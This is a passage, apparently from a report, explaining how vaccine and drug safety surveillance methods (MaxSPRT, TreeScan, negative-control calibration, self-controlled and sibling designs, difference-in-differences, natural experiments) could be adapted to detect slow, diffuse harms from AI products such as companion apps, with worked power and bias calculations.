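*Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes the cycle for a meningitis vaccine that American adolescents began receiving in 2005.

1. Define the exposed group. Anyone aged 11 to 17 who gets the vaccine counts as exposed for the next 42 days.
2. Count the outcomes. Each health plan searches its records for a few diagnoses chosen in advance, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. It sends the coordinating centre only totals by week, age and sex.
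3. Calculate the expected count. Guillain-Barré syndrome normally affects about 1.4 people per 100,000 a year, so the analyst multiplies that rate by the total time vaccinated people spent at risk.
4. Test whether the observed count exceeds the expected count by more than chance would explain.
5. If it does not, wait a week, add the new data to the old and test again. Stop when the test gives a signal or the expected count reaches a limit set at the start.

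After 106 weeks and about 120,000 doses, the team expected 0.18 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and found none. It expected 7.5 cases of facial paralysis and found seven.

The team also compared vaccinated adolescents with others who had a routine check-up without the vaccine. A comparison group from the same weeks avoids a problem with past rates, which are misleading if a disease becomes more common or doctors start recording it differently. But the group becomes too small when nearly everyone gets the vaccine quickly.

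Lieu and colleagues wanted outcomes that were serious, clearly defined and biologically plausible, and that had already appeared in spontaneous reports. The weekly tests therefore checked existing suspicions. Slow harms from AI seldom produce reports, so analysts would need another source of suspected harms to test.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

If a product is harmless, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the analyst uses it once. The observed count still drifts above and below the expected count by chance, so an analyst who tests every week and stops the first time the count is unusually high will raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

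With ten equally spaced tests of accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. With 100 tests, it is about 37%. Ten tests that each used only new data would give a false alarm 40% of the time. The chance rises more slowly here because each test includes all the data from the earlier ones. If the testing never ends, a false alarm is certain. Monthly employment dashboards carry the same risk when readers treat each new low as a discovery.

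### A test designed for repetition

The Vaccine Safety Datalink first tried a method from the 1940s called the sequential probability ratio test. It compares how well the data fit with no extra risk and with one relative risk that the analyst picks beforehand. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that for one childhood vaccine the method gave opposite results depending on whether the team had picked a relative risk of 1.2 or 2. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, then developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses whichever relative risk above 1 fits the data best.

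Suppose there are n observed events and μ expected events, and that counts vary as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution). For a relative risk r, the probability of the observed count divided by its probability under no effect is

e^((1 − r)μ) × r^n

This ratio is largest when r = n/μ. Substituting that value and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

LLR = n ln(n/μ) − (n − μ)

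The formula applies when n is greater than μ. Otherwise the LLR is zero, because the test looks only for increases. With 60 events observed and 40 expected, the LLR is 60 × ln 1.5 − 20, or about 4.33, so the data are about 76 times as probable under a relative risk of 1.5 as under no effect.

The analyst compares the LLR with a critical value that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, however often the test is repeated before the limit. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) lists these values. The critical value is 3.82 if surveillance stops at 50 expected events, 3.95 at 100 and 4.32 at 1,000. It rises with the limit because longer surveillance allows more opportunities for a false alarm. A count of 60 against 40 expected therefore produces a signal under all three limits, though only barely when the limit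 is 1,000.

Repeated testing raises the number of events needed for a signal. When 40 events are expected, a single ordinary test needs 52 observed events, and MaxSPRT with a limit of 50 needs 59.

Very early in surveillance, one or two events can be enough to produce a signal. In the meningitis vaccine study, one case of low platelets appeared by week 12, when the team expected 0.083. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) was 1.58, below the critical value of 2.86, but a second case that week would have raised it to 4.45. No more cases appeared that year, and the LLR fell to 0.63 by week 52. Kulldorff and Silva recommend ignoring any signal based on fewer than about four events. This rule lowers the critical value for later signals, so real signals usually come sooner at a given level of power.

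### A test on known drug harms

Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tested whether the method could find known harms. They took old records from nine American health plans and analysed them as if the data were just arriving. They chose five pairs of a drug and a harm it was known to cause, and two pairs with no known causal link as negative controls. The drugs included the painkillers rofecoxib and celecoxib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, and the outcomes included heart attacks and muscle breakdown.

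MaxSPRT gave a signal for four of the five known harms, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and missed the fifth. It gave no false alarms on the two negative controls. The number of events needed for a signal varied widely between drugs.

The detections are good evidence that routine insurance records can reveal drug harms. The absence of false alarms is much weaker evidence, because a system that wrongly flagged 28% of harmless pairs would still have about an even chance of flagging neither of the two tested. The researchers also knew which outcome to examine for each drug, which nobody would know for a new product.

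In a follow-up study, *Early adverse drug event signal detection within population-based health networks*, Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2009) relaxed the rules for who counted as a new user or a new case. This increased exposed time and diagnoses by about 10–20%, and signals tended to come 10 to 16 months earlier. An analyst who could change such rules during surveillance could make a signal appear a year earlier or later.

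Sequential tests do not always detect harm sooner than spontaneous reports. Lieu and colleagues applied one such test, MaxSPRT, to past data on a rotavirus vaccine that caused bowel obstruction in infants. It gave a signal in May 1999, after 16 weeks. Doctors' reports were drawing attention to the problem at about the same time. Doctors could recognise the harm because it was rare and severe and appeared within days or weeks of vaccination.

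### Ten signals in three years

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink's use of these methods on new vaccines. The network covered 9.2 million people a year and monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes. In three years it produced ten signals, nine of which were spurious.

The real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. According to Davis, children who received it were about twice as likely to have seizures (relative risk 1.98) as those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. The CDC then recommended separate injections for most children's first dose.

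With 25 to 35 vaccine-outcome pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, chance alone should have produced one or two false alarms. Yih and colleagues traced the nine alarms to chance, the only cause that sequential testing corrects for, and to several others, including inaccurate background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, wrong diagnosis codes and changes in coding over time.

Davis describes how a change in recording reversed a result. The team tested the system on old data about two whooping-cough vaccines. They expected the newer vaccine to cause fewer seizures, but it appeared to cause more. The health plans had been getting better at collecting data, so recorded seizures rose during the same years that the newer vaccine replaced the older one. When the team adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

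### Searching thousands of outcomes

MaxSPRT tests one suspected harm at a time. An analyst who tested 1,000 outcomes separately at the 5% level would expect 50 false alarms from a harmless product. Tree-based scanning, often called TreeScan after the software, tests many outcomes together and corrects for the number of tests.

The method uses the tree structure of diagnosis codes. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving food along, is a single leaf on the large branch of digestive diseases. The program calculates a log-likelihood ratio for every leaf and every branch, so it can find an excess of one rare disease or a small excess spread over many related ones.

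It then keeps the largest ratio and generates thousands of artificial datasets in which the drug has no effect, recording the largest ratio in each. If the real maximum is higher than 95% of the artificial ones, the leaf or branch that produced it is a signal. This correction accounts for the overlap between branches, which simply dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among all the tests would ignore.

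*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 studies that used or developed TreeScan up to May 2025. Four used data from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, two used Sentinel and one used Danish population registers. Of the 16 vaccine studies, 11 used a version that also searches over time. This version looks for days after vaccination when a diagnosis is unusually frequent among vaccinated people, so it needs no unvaccinated group. It works for a seizure that tends to come a week after an injection, but a harm that built up evenly over several years would produce no cluster.

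Only one of the vaccine studies used a sequential version of the scan. Repeating an ordinary scan every month would bring back the problem of repeated testing, in addition to the problem of testing thousands of outcomes. Li and colleagues also note that confounding can produce misleading results, and that small samples can produce false signals when an outcome has a background count of zero.

Kulldorff proposed tree-based scanning in 2003 to monitor deaths from occupational disease. Occupation codes form a tree, so the method could search payroll records for job losses among translators, all language professionals, or a still broader group without anyone having to name the occupation in advance.

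### What Sentinel does now

The FDA built Sentinel mainly to answer specific questions about a drug, but minutes of a meeting between the FDA and drug companies describe searches without a prior suspicion, known as signal identification, as "now routine" in Sentinel. The minutes also list 12 labelling changes, one product withdrawal and 46 safety surveillance activities among the regulatory uses of Sentinel's analyses. The Sentinel Initiative's *Signal Identification* page lists a completed project on applying tree-based scanning to electronic health records, and work in progress on detecting harms in pregnancy.

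The data are often not good enough. A Sentinel System (2024) presentation cites a review by Maro and colleagues of 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021. The agency judged Sentinel's standard data and tools insufficient for 197 of them, or 60%. A main reason was that insurance claims lack clinical detail. Sentinel has since linked claims to fuller health records for more than 20 million people.

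### How many events a small effect requires

Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of expected events needed is approximately

μ = [(1.645 + 0.842 × √RR)/(RR − 1)]²

where RR is the true relative risk. The figure 1.645 sets the threshold for a signal, in standard deviations above the expected count, and 0.842 is the further margin that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. The difference between RR and 1 appears squared in the denominator, so halving the excess risk roughly quadruples the number of events needed.

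The last column below is calculated for one million exposed people and an outcome that normally affects 2 in every 1,000 people a year. This is the rate of hospital contacts for depression in the earlier companion-app example.

| True relative risk | Expected events needed | Extra events caused | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 29 | 14 | 5 days |
| 1.1 | about 640 | 64 | 4 months |
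| 1.02 | about 15,560 | 311 | 8 years |

These times include only the wait for enough events to accumulate once the harm begins to appear. The wait is shorter for common outcomes. The benefits agency that refused 20,000 valid claims a year would pass 640 expected wrongful refusals in under two weeks, if someone could identify every one.

Repeated testing requires more events in total than a single test. Kulldorff and Silva calculate that MaxSPRT needs a limit of 50 expected events to have 80% power to detect a relative risk of 1.5, while a single test needs 29. But when MaxSPRT signals, it does so after about 20 expected events on average, earlier than the single test. With a limit of 10, it would miss the same harm 72% of the time, so reaching that limit without a signal is weak evidence of safety.

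### When the bias is larger than the effect

A national register can therefore hold enough events to detect even a relative risk of 1.02, but the calculation assumes that the expected count is exactly right. Suppose a companion app is harmless, but its users would have had 5% more hospital contacts for depression than the analyst expected because they were lonelier to begin with. This bias hardly matters with 29 expected events, where it adds one or two cases, but with 15,560 it adds 778. The LLR is then about 19, far above any published critical value. Monitoring a million users would produce a false signal within about two years.

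If the app's true relative risk were 1.02, the same bias would make it look like 1.07. A 5% bias in the other direction would make the app appear to protect its users.

Biases of 5% would be small for vaccine research. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) monitored 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as hepatitis C. They calculated expected counts from the previous year's records, adjusting for age and sex, and tested monthly for nine months.

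| Correction used | Outcomes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Bias correction only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated tests did. The false alarms appeared even though there were only 8.5 cases per outcome on average by the end of the study, so the biases behind them must often have been large.

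One of the outcomes was a bruised toe. In an earlier analysis of the same vaccine, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) expected 3.4 cases in the four weeks after vaccination and found 14, a clear signal. When they compared vaccinated people with themselves at other times, the relative risk was 1.07 and the signal disappeared. They also tested 25 variants of the common study designs, and none could clearly detect the weakest simulated effect, a relative risk of 1.5, without more false alarms. Better comparison groups can reduce bias, but a diffuse harm from AI might raise risk by a tenth as much or less.

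### What an AI version would have to specify in advance

Before the first test, analysts would have to write down the choices they could otherwise change after seeing the results. The right-hand column below gives one possible plan for a companion app.

| Choice | Meningitis vaccine | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A recorded dose | First month with at least 20 days of use, from the company's logs |
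| Time at risk | 42 days | Each of the first five years of use, counted separately |
| Outcome | Four specific diagnoses | First hospital contact for depression |
| Expected count | Past rates, or adolescents at check-ups | Light users with the same age, sex and medical history |
| Testing | Weekly | Monthly |
| Limit | 1 to 8 expected events in the version using past rates | Enough events to detect the smallest increase worth acting on |

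The main difficulty with slow harms is the time at risk. Kulldorff and Silva point out that the count for people who started a drug by a given date is incomplete until their risk period ends. That meant waiting six weeks for the meningitis vaccine, but it would mean waiting five years for a harm with a five-year risk period. Counting each year of use separately would give earlier results for the first year, but there would be more tests to correct for. Lieu and colleagues also warn that when an illness develops gradually, someone may have to read the medical records to find out whether it began before the exposure.

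The plan must also cover what happens when the developer replaces the model. Suppose a company releases a new version every three months, and one version in four raises the risk by 10%. With a million users, only 500 events would be expected while each version is in use, fewer than the 640 needed to detect that increase. Combining all four versions would provide more events but dilute the relative risk to 1.025, which would take about 10,000 expected events, or five years of data, to detect.

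Finally, a monitoring program needs funding and a rule for choosing which signals to investigate. Davis attributes part of the Vaccine Safety Datalink's success to ten-year funding cycles and to investigators' freedom to publish unwelcome findings. For the meningitis vaccine, the team proposed following up signals with a relative risk of at least 2. The same rule for AI would exclude almost every diffuse harm, while a threshold of 1.02 would produce many signals caused by bias.

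## Separating AI's effects from other causes

People who take antidepressants are more likely to attempt suicide than people who don't, largely because doctors prescribe them for depression. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The condition that leads to a treatment also raises the risk of the outcome, so the treatment can look harmful even if it does nothing or helps.

Chatbots raise the same problem, because people may start using them when they are lonely, sleeping badly or waiting for a therapist. Parikh and colleagues outline a study of chatbot use and new depression in 13- to 17-year-olds. The study would exclude anyone with an earlier diagnosis, but they still list this kind of selection among its main difficulties. Symptoms usually begin before a diagnosis, so a teenager who becomes depressed in March, downloads a companion app in April and sees a doctor in June would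 appear in the data as a healthy new user who later became depressed. An analyst can ignore diagnoses in the first few months of use, but would also miss any harm that develops that quickly.

In employment data, the bias may be in the opposite direction. If thriving firms adopt AI first, their staff will keep their jobs more often than other workers, and AI will seem to protect employment.

Calendar time is the other main confounder. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while central banks were raising interest rates and health services were still dealing with backlogs from the pandemic. Any later rise in unemployment or depression would coincide with the spread of AI, even if something else caused the rise. In drug studies, patients usually start treatment on different dates over many years, so an analyst can compare treated and untreated people within the same month. This comparison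 is harder with AI because so many people started using it within a few years and some changes reached everyone on the same day.

### Active comparators

An active comparator is another treatment for the same condition. The analyst compares people who start a drug with people who start a different drug for the same illness, rather than with people who take nothing, so both groups were ill enough to need treatment.

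A study of a companion app might compare its new users with people who started a meditation app or online therapy in the same month. The analyst would estimate each person's propensity score, the probability of choosing the companion app given everything in the records, and compare people with similar scores. The result is reliable only if, among people with similar scores, the choice was unrelated to their risk of depression.

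Comparing users of an AI product with people who use meditation or therapy services probably does not isolate the effects of AI. People who choose therapy may have more family support, which no register records. Many meditation and therapy services now include AI, so the comparison group may be exposed too. If both products did equal harm, the relative risk would be 1 and the comparison would not detect the harm.

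### How often health records agree with trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so distress cannot affect who receives it. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) used trials to test how well active comparators and propensity scores work. For their project, RCT-DUPLICATE, the team chose 32 drug trials that seemed possible to emulate with American insurance records. They copied each trial's eligibility rules, treatments and outcome, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and registered every plan before looking at the results.

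The correlation between the database results and the trial results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with the records, and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this split afterwards, so it may exaggerate the difference. The hazard ratios below can be read like relative risks, and a figure under 1 favours the drug being tested.

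| Trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| EMPA-REG (diabetes) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

For the diabetes drugs, adjustment removed most of a large false benefit and left an estimate close to the trial's. For the lung disease treatment, the records showed harm where the trial had found a benefit. Doctors may have given the stronger treatment to patients who were sicker in ways the insurance records did not capture. But the records study also differed from the trial in other ways, and Wang and Schneeweiss say such explanations are hard to separate.

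In the 29 pairs with comparable ratios, the database study's estimate differed from the trial's by a median factor of about 1.13. Some of that gap is due to chance, but a diffuse harm with a relative risk of 1.1 would still be smaller than the typical disagreement between a carefully designed database study and a trial.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later review of more trials, found weaker agreement. Across 106 pairs of a randomised trial and a database study imitating it, the correlation between results was 0.58, or 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closer imitation. On average, the database studies' estimates were not clearly higher or lower than the trials'. Agreement was poorer when a treatment took time to work, and only eight pairs involved a delayed effect. The review also excluded behavioural and educational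 interventions because they are hard to standardise and measure. Chatbot use is a behaviour and its harms may be slow, so a chatbot study would probably be less reliable than these studies.

### Self-controlled designs

A self-controlled design compares different periods in the same person's life, so anything stable about the person cancels out, including genes, upbringing and lifelong loneliness. In a self-controlled case series, the analyst takes people who had the outcome and compares how often it occurred in exposed and unexposed periods. In a case-crossover study, the analyst starts from the date of the outcome and checks whether the person was more likely to be exposed just before it than at some earlier time.

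Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) write in their review, *Core Concepts*, that these designs suit exposures with brief effects and outcomes that start suddenly on a known date. Slow harms have neither feature. In *Signal detection for recently approved products*, Zhou, Douglas and colleagues ran a self-controlled case series on three fairly new drugs, two antidepressants and an arthritis drug, looking mostly for side effects already on their labels. Their main analysis flagged every acute outcome but did worse on those that develop slowly. For example, it did not flag high blood pressure for either antidepressant. It did flag lymphoma, a slow disease, for the arthritis drug, so the method may detect a strong effect even when it is poorly suited to the outcome.

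Comparing people with themselves also doesn't control for causes that change over time. A person whose relationship ends may start using a companion app and become depressed in the same month, and researchers using this design would attribute the depression to the app.

Growing use of AI creates another error in case-crossover studies. Suppose 10% of people use a harmless app in January and 20% in June, and use in one month is unrelated to use in the other. Among people who enter hospital in June, 18% used the app only in June (0.2 × 0.9) and 8% only in January (0.1 × 0.8). The study would give an odds ratio of 18/8, or 2.25. An analyst can correct for this by dividing by the same ratio among people who stayed well, but that works only if use grew equally fast in both groups. If distress leads people to the app, use will have grown faster among those who fell ill.

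Bias can remain even with a sudden outcome. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* describes a self-controlled study of whether antibiotics raise the risk of tears or bulges in the body's main artery. The researchers also tested drugs that should have no effect on the artery. In three American databases, the average rate ratios for these drugs were 1.18, 1.21 and 1.31, rather than the 1 expected without bias.

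### Sibling comparisons

Siblings share parents, a home and about half of the genes that vary between people. Comparing an exposed child with an unexposed sibling therefore removes much of what differs between families.

Comparing siblings changed the result in research on paracetamol (acetaminophen) in pregnancy and autism. Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) used Swedish registers to follow about 2.5 million children born between 1995 and 2019, 7.5% of whom had been exposed to the drug before birth. In the whole population, exposed children had a slightly higher rate of autism (hazard ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). Among full siblings, the hazard ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). The original association probably came from something that families share, such as genes or the mother's health.

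A Danish study of more than 1.5 million children found no significant increase in autism risk with Tylenol use during pregnancy, either across the population or between siblings. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children*, an article from a University of Minnesota news service, gives hazard ratios of 1.03 for the population and 1.09 for siblings. The sibling estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 0.91 to 1.27, because it relies only on families whose children differ in exposure.

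In the raw Danish figures, by contrast, doctors had diagnosed autism in 1.8% of exposed children and 3.0% of the others, as if the drug protected against it. A likely reason is that many exposed children were born late in the study and had less time to receive a diagnosis, because prescriptions rose after Denmark restricted over-the-counter sales of large packs in 2013.

Sibling comparisons work less well for companion apps than for paracetamol in pregnancy, because teenagers decide for themselves whether to use an app, whereas the mother decides whether to take paracetamol. If only one of two siblings uses an app, the reason is probably something they do not share, such as bullying or a lack of friends, so pairs that differ in app use also tend to differ in distress. Siblings also usually reach the same age in different years. A sister who turned 15 in 2021 could not have used ChatGPT at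 that age, while a brother who turned 15 in 2025 could, but those years also differed in many other ways.

### Negative controls and calibration

Negative controls, like the bruised toe in the swine flu vaccine study, could also reveal bias in studies of AI. If a study finds that users of a companion app have more ingrown toenails than non-users, the app is not the reason, and the study's other results may be biased in a similar way.

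In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013) repeated three published drug-safety analyses, then applied the same methods to drugs that do not appear to cause the outcome. An unbiased test would flag about 5% of these drugs. A method comparing treated and untreated patients flagged 17 of 34 (50%). A case-control method, which compares past drug use in sick and healthy people, and a self-controlled case series each flagged 33 of 46 (72%).

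Their remedy, empirical calibration, uses the size of these errors to adjust the main result. Let y be the logarithm of the relative risk, s its standard error, and μ and σ the average and standard deviation of the bias among the negative controls, also in logarithms. The test statistic becomes

z = (y − μ)/√(σ² + s²)

Suppose a companion-app study finds a relative risk of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.03 on the log scale. The ordinary test statistic is ln(1.2)/0.03, or about 6, which would almost never occur by chance. But if the controls have an average relative risk of 1.05 and σ is 0.1, the calibrated statistic is (ln(1.2) − ln(1.05))/√(0.1² + 0.03²), or about 1.3. A harmless app would produce a result at least that extreme about 20% of the time.

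More data would reduce s but not σ. In this example, even with unlimited users, a result would be significant only if the measured relative risk were above about 1.28. When Schuemie and colleagues applied calibration to published drug studies, at least 54% of the significant findings stopped being significant.

The range of error is wide in recent work too. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration and none were afterwards. The researchers calculated that 95% of estimates would fall between 0.88 and 1.18 when there was no true effect, so a relative risk of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

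Calibration can also make results more consistent across databases. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared 17 depression treatments in four insurance databases, producing 17,718 estimates that covered side effects such as nausea and stroke. Of the comparisons with enough data in all four databases, 58% showed little disagreement between databases before calibration and 83% did after it. The results also matched four of five findings from randomised trials.

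Bupropion was the exception. In trials, this antidepressant causes fewer sexual problems than several others, but in one database, people who started it had a 43% higher rate of recorded loss of libido than people who started sertraline. Schuemie and colleagues suggest that doctors may choose bupropion for patients who are already worried about such problems. If so, confounding by indication remained after both the calibration and an adjustment using tens of thousands of recorded characteristics.

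Studies of companion apps could contain the same error. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that calibration assumes the negative controls and the outcome of interest share the same causal structure. Ingrown toenail diagnoses can show that app users see doctors more often, but they cannot show the effect of loneliness on depression, because loneliness does not cause ingrown toenails. A better control would be depression recorded before the person started using the app, which loneliness could have caused but the app could not.

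### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The E-value describes how strong an unmeasured confounder must be to explain a result away. Suppose the confounder is x times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of the outcome by x. It can then inflate the relative risk by a factor of at most x²/(2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed relative risk and solving for x gives

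E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

| Relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.16 |
| 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 1.5 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 19.5 |

The size of the association helped establish in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had roughly ten times the risk of nonsmokers, and nobody could name another factor strong enough to account for the difference. If AI users had 1.2 times the risk of some harm, a factor that was about 1.7 times as common among them and raised the risk about 1.7 times could be enough to account for it.

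Loneliness could easily produce a relative risk of 1.2 for depression among app users, even if the app has no effect. Suppose 40% of users and 20% of other people are lonely, and lonely people are 2.25 times as likely as others to become depressed. If r is the risk for someone who is not lonely, the average risk is r × (0.6 + 0.4 × 2.25), or 1.5r, among users and r × (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.25), or 1.25r, among everyone else. The relative risk is therefore 1.5r / 1.25r, or 1.2.

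The E-value is the minimum strength a confounder would need to fully explain a relative risk. A confounder that is 1.7 times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk by 1.7 fully explains a relative risk of 1.2 only if nearly every exposed person has it. If 34% of users and 20% of others were lonely, and loneliness multiplied the risk by 1.7, loneliness alone would produce a relative risk of only about 1.09. Critics also point out that the E-value contains no information beyond the relative risk. It cannot show whether a confounder exists, and it ignores errors in the exposure record.

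### Difference-in-differences

A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. This removes the effects of stable differences between the groups and of anything else that changes during that period and affects both equally.

Suppose some benefits offices install a screening program at the start of 2023. Between 2022 and 2026, successful appeals rise from 20 to 26 per 1,000 claims in those offices and from 18 to 22 in the others. The estimated effect is (26 − 20) − (22 − 18), or 2 extra successful appeals per 1,000 claims.

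The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. Nobody can observe that, so analysts check whether the groups changed in parallel before the program began. This check is often weak. Suppose appeals were already growing by 0.5 per 1,000 more each year at the adopting offices than at the comparison offices. Over four years, that difference would add up to 2 per 1,000, the entire estimated effect. If the analyst checks one earlier year and the standard error is 0.5, they would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. Finding no difference in trends before adoption therefore supports the assumption only if the data were precise enough to detect a difference large enough to matter.

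Organisations also choose when to adopt AI. An office may buy AI software because its backlog is growing, and the backlog could itself cause more mistakes. In studies of jobs, the occupations most exposed to AI may also be the most sensitive to interest rates.

Slow harms can also be missed when offices adopt the program at different times. Suppose it adds one wrongful refusal per 1,000 claims in its first year, two in its second, and one more each year after that. In 2026, the rate rises by one per 1,000 at an office that installs the program that year, but it rises by the same amount at an office that installed it in 2023. If the analyst uses the early adopter for comparison, the program appears to have no effect. Newer methods avoid this error by using only offices that have not yet adopted the program for comparison, but eventually there are none left.

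### Outages, staged roll-outs and Italy's ChatGPT block

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health or work. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new AI laws and changes in safety filters as natural experiments.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The block applied to people in Italy whether or not they were lonely or about to lose their job, while neighbouring countries kept the service. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found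 that Italians made more use of tools for getting round the block.

A later version of their study, covering more than 36,000 users, had different results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Results may therefore depend on the sample and the measure of output even when an event removes confounding.

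Four weeks is also short for detecting health effects. In a country with one million users and 2 hospital contacts for depression per 1,000 people a year, a four-week block would cover about 150 contacts, enough to detect a change of about a fifth but not a tenth. A ten-hour outage would cover about two. Blocks and outages may reveal dependence on a tool because people lose it suddenly, but a harm that took five years to develop would not disappear in a month.

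Staged roll-outs are more promising because the groups can differ in exposure for longer. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared national health survey answers from students at colleges that got access earlier and later. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a diffuse harm of the kind that other methods struggle to detect.

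ChatGPT became available in much of the world on the same day, so its launch offers no equivalent comparison. But software companies often test a new version on randomly chosen accounts before releasing it to everyone. If an AI company kept a record of who got which version and a statistics office linked it to hospital records, the random assignment would keep both distress and calendar time from biasing the comparison. These tests usually last only weeks, though, and compare two versions of a product rather than AI with no AI.

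### When one person's use affects others

Most drug studies assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's health. Vaccines are an exception, because vaccinated people also protect those around them. Epidemiologists call this effect on other people interference, and Parikh and colleagues expect it to be common with AI. For example, one person's activity can change what a recommendation algorithm shows to friends who use no AI tools.

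Suppose half of one million adults use a companion app, and that without it 10 per 1,000 would become depressed each year. The app raises the rate among users to 12. Users also spend less time with their friends, which raises the rate among non-users to 11. Comparing the two groups would give a relative risk of 12/11, or 1.09, and an estimate of 500 extra cases a year, although the app caused 1,500, including 500 among non-users.

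Interference can also make a harm look like a benefit. If each freelance translator who uses AI gains one client and each one who does not loses one, users end up two clients ahead of non-users. Comparing the two groups would count the non-users' losses as part of AI's benefit, although the total amount of work had not changed.

One remedy is to compare whole towns, schools or labour markets with different levels of use. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in France with a programme that helped young people find jobs, randomly varying the share of eligible job seekers who were offered help in 235 areas, from none to all. Part of the participants' gains came at the expense of others looking for work. Boundaries around such areas are harder to draw with AI. A translator in Aarhus may lose a client to a chatbot user in Lisbon, so comparing Danish towns would miss the loss.

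### When the product keeps changing

Analysing several versions of a model together dilutes the measured harm from any one of them, as in the earlier example of quarterly releases. Parikh and colleagues point out that even one version is not a single treatment, because the model adapts to each user.

Shorter study periods can separate the effects of different versions of an AI system, but not the effects of its adapting to each user. Someone who writes about despair gets different answers from someone who asks for recipes. The answers may then affect the person's mood, which affects what they write next. If heavy use makes people lonelier and loneliness leads to heavier use, loneliness is both a result of earlier use and a confounder of later use. Adjusting for loneliness in the usual way removes part of the harm from the estimate, but ignoring it leaves the estimate confounded.

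Parikh and colleagues recommend marginal structural models, which are designed for this problem. These models give more weight to people whose AI use was unusual given their history, so that past loneliness no longer predicts use in the weighted data. But the analyst needs repeated measurements of loneliness, which would have to come from surveys.

The designs differ in how well they cope with interference and changing versions.

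| Design | One person's use affects others | The product changes |
|---|---|---|
| Active comparator | Partly: effects that reach both groups equally cancel out | Works for people who start in the same month and are followed through one version |
| Self-controlled | Works only if other people's use stays steady | Works within one version |
| Siblings | Fails if siblings affect each other | Fails if siblings used different versions at the same age |
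| Negative controls | Do not detect it | Need repeating for each version |
| Difference-in-differences | Works between areas with little contact | Works over short periods |
| Block or staged roll-out | Works if it covers a whole country or region | Works if the version stays fixed |

A staged roll-out by region, with the software version held fixed, is the best way to address both problems. Developers of consumer chatbots are unlikely to offer this because they compete by releasing new models. A benefits agency or hospital system has more control. It could introduce screening software in randomly chosen regions first and require the supplier to keep the same version for two years, except for urgent fixes.

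## How long past systems took to detect harm

Some harms would take much longer than two years to detect, even if a benefits agency kept its screening software unchanged for that long. Detection delay is the time from when exposure starts to when a signal appears. The times to confirmation and to action are measured separately. The best-dated examples come from medicines, and an example involving jobs comes from American manufacturing.

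### The parts of the delay

Six things take up the time between a product's launch and a response to its harms.

1. Uptake. Enough people have to start using the product.
2. Development. The harm takes time to appear in each person.
3. Data lag. Records reach analysts weeks or months after the events.
4. Accumulation. Enough events have to occur to stand out from chance.
5. Confirmation. Researchers check the signal with a better design or other data.
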